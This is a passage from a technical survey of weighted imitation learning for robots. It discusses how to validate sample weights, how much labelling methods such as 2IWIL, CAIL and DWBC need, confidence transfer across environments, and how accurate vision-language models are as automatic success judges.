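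Neither check shows whether the right samples get high weights. To test that, someone has to label a small set of samples for quality, and the scorer must not have trained on those labels. Tang and colleagues did this twice. In pools that were half clean and half noisy, a randomly chosen clean action had a higher advantage than a randomly chosen noisy one 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. They also reviewed every step of 70 human demonstrations of inserting a tube and marked the faults. If the advantages were unrelated to the faults, half of the faulty steps would have advantages below their trajectory's median.

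| Fault | Steps marked | In the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 484 | 71.3% |
| Detour | 978 | 64.0% |
| Jerky movement | 294 | 50.7% |

The advantages detected wasted time but not jerkiness, probably because a jerky movement can still make progress towards the goal. An average over all three faults would have hidden this difference.

The last check is to shuffle the weights among the samples and train again. The histogram and the effective sample size over the whole dataset stay the same, so any difference in performance comes from which samples got which weights. In AWLS's tests, the real weights gave a success rate of 62.2%, shuffled weights 55.3% and equal weights 55.9%. Shuffled weights did about as well as equal weights, so uneven weights did little harm in themselves, and the gain came from the advantages. However, with 240 test runs per version, each difference has a standard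 error of about 4 points, so a gain of 7 points is encouraging but not conclusive. Weights that apply to whole trajectories should be shuffled between trajectories, not between single steps.

Shuffling is also the only one of these checks that can detect fading, because the other three test only the weights, not the policy. If training with the real weights gives a better policy than training with shuffled ones early on, but the gap then closes, the weights no longer affect what the policy does, though they may still be correct.

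## How much labelling the methods need

Most of the methods need labelled data to produce the weights, and checking whether the right samples get high weights also takes some labels. The amounts look small, but many experiments also used true rewards or similar information, which people would have to replace with their own judgements outside a simulator.

### What each method was given

| Method | Labels in the original tests | Count per task or dataset | What else it relies on |
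|---|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL, IC-GAIL | Scores for 20% of state-action pairs | 4 to 500 scores | Scores that are correct probabilities |
| CAIL | A ranking of 5% of trajectories | 10 trajectories | An informative learned reward |
| DWBC | A separate expert set | 1 to 70 trajectories | An assumed expert share |
| WGAIL | None | 0 | Good demonstrations that resemble each other |
| BCND | None | 0 | Good actions that are the most common ones |

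For 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, labelling 20% of the state-action pairs meant 500 confidence scores on HalfCheetah but only 4 on Hopper. Collecting the scores could take many more human judgements than these counts. If ten people voted on whether each pair was optimal, the 120 scores on Ant would take 1,200 votes. Where the correct confidence is 0.5, the share of "optimal" votes would still have a standard error of 0.16. Wu and colleagues tested random errors of about this size on Ant, and both methods tolerated them.

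CAIL's ten ranked trajectories give 45 comparisons, but a labeller using an efficient sorting procedure needs to make at most 22. The rest follow from those, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Ranking all 200 trajectories could take 1,246 comparisons or more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Reacher, more rankings barely changed CAIL's return.

DWBC's expert set was a single trajectory in five of its 36 datasets. Supplying an expert trajectory takes a different kind of effort from labelling, because someone has to perform the task well instead of judging a recording of it.

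### What each kind of label leaves out

| Label | What someone has to do | What the learner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Estimate a probability for each step | Whether different judges use the same scale |
| Ranking | Compare whole trajectories | How far apart they are, and whether even the best is good |
| Expert example | Perform the task well | How good any other behaviour is |
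| Success flag | Check the final result | Which steps helped, and how skilful the run was |

Scores carry the most information, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a cautious person may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic person would. Rankings avoid this problem. However, a ranking of ten failures looks like a ranking of ten successes, so it helps to also flag whether the best trajectory succeeded.

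Success flags take the least work to collect of the four, especially in a simulator, but keeping only the successful runs changes what the data contains. *DreamVLA* (2026), which trains humanoid robots on simulated runs, filters its data this way. It notes that difficult scenes may then supply fewer examples and that successful runs may contain little corrective behaviour. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts in easy scenes and 30 of 100 in hard scenes. Hard scenes make up half of the attempts but only 24% of the successes (30 of 125).

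Dividing each success's weight by the success rate in its kind of scene would restore the balance. However, it would reduce the effective sample size from 125 to 91 and would not supply the missing corrections.

### Why halving the error takes four times as many labels

The square root in 2IWIL's error bound comes from averaging. If n independent scores each have standard deviation σ, their average has a standard error of

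$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

2IWIL estimates the expert share by averaging the scores. If a third of the pool is optimal and the correct scores are all close to 0 or 1, their standard deviation is about 0.47. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.24 with Hopper's 4 scores, 0.043 with Ant's 120 and 0.021 with HalfCheetah's 500. Halving HalfCheetah's error would take 2,000 scores. With 4 scores, the chance that none of the scored pairs came from the optimal policy is about one in five.

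The classifier's estimated risk is also an average over scored pairs, so its error bound shrinks at the same rate, but the policy's return may not improve accordingly. A classifier that misjudges 1% of steps could ruin a hopping policy if those are the steps where the robot lands. Another classifier could misjudge many steps with little effect on the policy's actions if they occur in states where every demonstrator acts alike. The bound also only compares the classifier with the best one in its family, which may be poor.

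The number of scores was a poor guide to performance in Wu and colleagues' results, as the contrast between Hopper and Walker2d showed. Adversarial training also adds errors unrelated to labels. HalfCheetah had the most scores of any task, but they report that its discriminator got stuck partway through training, which significantly affected every method. They prove a similar bound for IC-GAIL, but only for a fixed policy, whereas training keeps changing the policy.

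### Supervision missing from the count

The simulated human scores for 2IWIL came from a classifier trained on demonstration data. If the classifier was trained on the whole HalfCheetah pool, the 500 scores depended on 2,500 labels identifying which policy produced each state-action pair. CAIL's rankings were also simulated, using the trajectories' true returns, so its tests don't include human ranking errors.

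DWBC's range-of-skill datasets contain much more hidden supervision. For one Hopper dataset, Xu and colleagues chose 11 expert trajectories by true return, which required knowing the returns of all 2,040. Without a reward function, someone would have to find trajectories of that quality by eye.

The assumed expert share also substitutes for labels. Checking a random sample of 100 trajectories could estimate it with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough if the share is near one half, but nearly useless if expert trajectories are rare. If the true share is 1%, the sample will contain no expert trajectories 37% of the time.

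Tuning a method can use more information than the method itself does. On Ant, CAIL worked stably only when the model's step size was within a tenfold range, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it needs tuning. They measured returns over 100 runs, so comparing five step sizes the same way would take 500 true returns, fifty times the number of ranked trajectories. WGAIL and BCND also have settings, such as when to stop updating the weights, which are harder to choose without labels.

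Researchers can also use true returns to choose which version of a policy to report. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using offline methods often compare candidate policies by running them in the environment, which the offline setting forbids. If ten checkpoints are equally good but their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues avoid this particular bias by averaging the last ten evaluations of each run.

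### Borrowing confidence from another environment

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* tries to avoid labelling the target demonstrations. It uses confidence scores from a related source environment where they are easy to get, such as a simulation of a real robot. The two environments can have different states and actions.

Training has three stages:

1. A source encoder turns each source state-action pair into a set of features, and a decoder learns to predict the pair's confidence from them. Both networks are then frozen.
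2. A target encoder learns to produce features that discriminators can't tell from the source features. Other discriminators do the same for the predicted confidences.
3. The decoder predicts a confidence for each target pair from the target encoder's features, and these confidences become the weights for imitation.

The discriminators compare single steps and short sequences of several lengths. For example, a robot making a burger places the bottom bun before the other ingredients. As a single step, placing the bun might match placing any other ingredient, but a sequence shows which comes first.

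The method assumes that matching actions in matching states lead to matching next states across the environments. The table compares it with unweighted GAIL and with GAIL weighted by the target's true confidences. The Reacher and Ant results are average returns, and the arm results are success rates.

| Source and target | Unweighted | Transferred confidence | True confidence | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
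| Reacher, one joint to two | −47.1 | −39.5 | −28.7 | 41% |
| Ant, four legs to five | 508 | 1,556 | 1,623 | 94% |
| Arm, seven joints to five, good and too-slow runs | 42.8% | 92.8% | 100% | 87% |
| Arm, seven joints to five, good, inaccurate and colliding runs | 21.2% | 52.4% | 59.6% | 81% |

Transferred confidences gave most of the benefit of true ones on three of the four tests. In the last row, the arm failed 40% of the time even with true confidences, so better labels alone wouldn't have solved the task.

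The closest competing method learns to translate states and actions between the two robots. It succeeded 49.5% of the time in the last test, about three percentage points less than confidence transfer. Cao, Wang and Sadigh report a p-value of 0.006 for this difference, but a one-sided unpaired test on their published means and standard deviations, with ten runs per method, gives about 0.3. Confidence transfer had a much clearer advantage in the other arm test, where the competing method succeeded 76.4% of the time. It also did better in a transfer from a simulated arm to a real one placing a cube on a shelf (p = 0.0052 for success).

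If most source demonstrations are good and most target ones are bad, perfectly matching the two sets of predicted confidences would label most of the target data as good. In practice, changing the source mixture had a modest effect. Ant's average return ranged from 1,346 to 1,525 across five mixtures, and Reacher's from −39.5 to −36.7. The method still needs confidences for the source data, so it saves work only when a simulator or an earlier project can supply them.

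### Automatic labels

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge from a recording whether a robot completed its task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. Judges did well when an object's movement showed the outcome, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on precise contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to predict success. Five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two points.

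Judges with these accuracies leave many failures in a filtered dataset. Suppose a pool has 300 successes and 700 failures, and a judge is equally accurate on both.

| Balanced accuracy | Successes kept | Failures kept | Failures in the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 77% | 231 | 161 | 41% |
| 60% | 180 | 280 | 61% |

A bias towards predicting success would let through even more failures.

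Accuracy can be much higher on a familiar robot. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned an open model on 52,598 robot episodes. The model reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of a robot in its training data, but 78.2% on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. It had scored 79.4% on the unfamiliar recordings before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning gave no benefit there. GPT-6 Astra, a newer general-purpose model than those in FailBench, scored 93.3% on the familiar robot with fewer images.

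RoboJev's judgements cost about $0.19 per 1,000 in processor time, so price is hardly an obstacle. Poor calibration is a bigger one, because weighting needs correct probabilities. RoboJev's average calibration error rose from 3 percentage points on the familiar robot to 15 on unfamiliar ones, and Chen warns against taking those probabilities at face value. Some videos also don't show the outcome, and a human labeller found 65 of 200 community recordings ambiguous.

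Errors matter more when a formula turns scores into exponential weights. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* derives scores from recorded states and uses

$$w=\min(e^{10\times\text{score}},\,2).$$

A score of 0 gives a weight of 1, and any score above about 0.07 gives the maximum weight of 2. Below that maximum, overestimating a score by 0.05 multiplies the weight by 1.65.

Other automatic labels come from the movement itself. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) scores each demonstration with a single Fourier transform, which separates its movements into slow and fast components. Discarding the lower-scoring half left demonstrations whose average quality was close to what perfect quality labels would have given. Path length was an unreliable alternative because it also depends on where the objects start. Kulkarni and colleagues report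 a 20% improvement on real robot tasks with half of the data, but the smoothness measure they used there also needs a signal that marks contacts or the boundaries between phases of the task. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* found that scores based only on actions miss structural defects that make policies worse.

Automatic labels therefore still need some human checking on the robot and task at hand. If a judge is right about 78% of the time, checking 100 random recordings estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Reducing the error to about 2 points takes 400 recordings.
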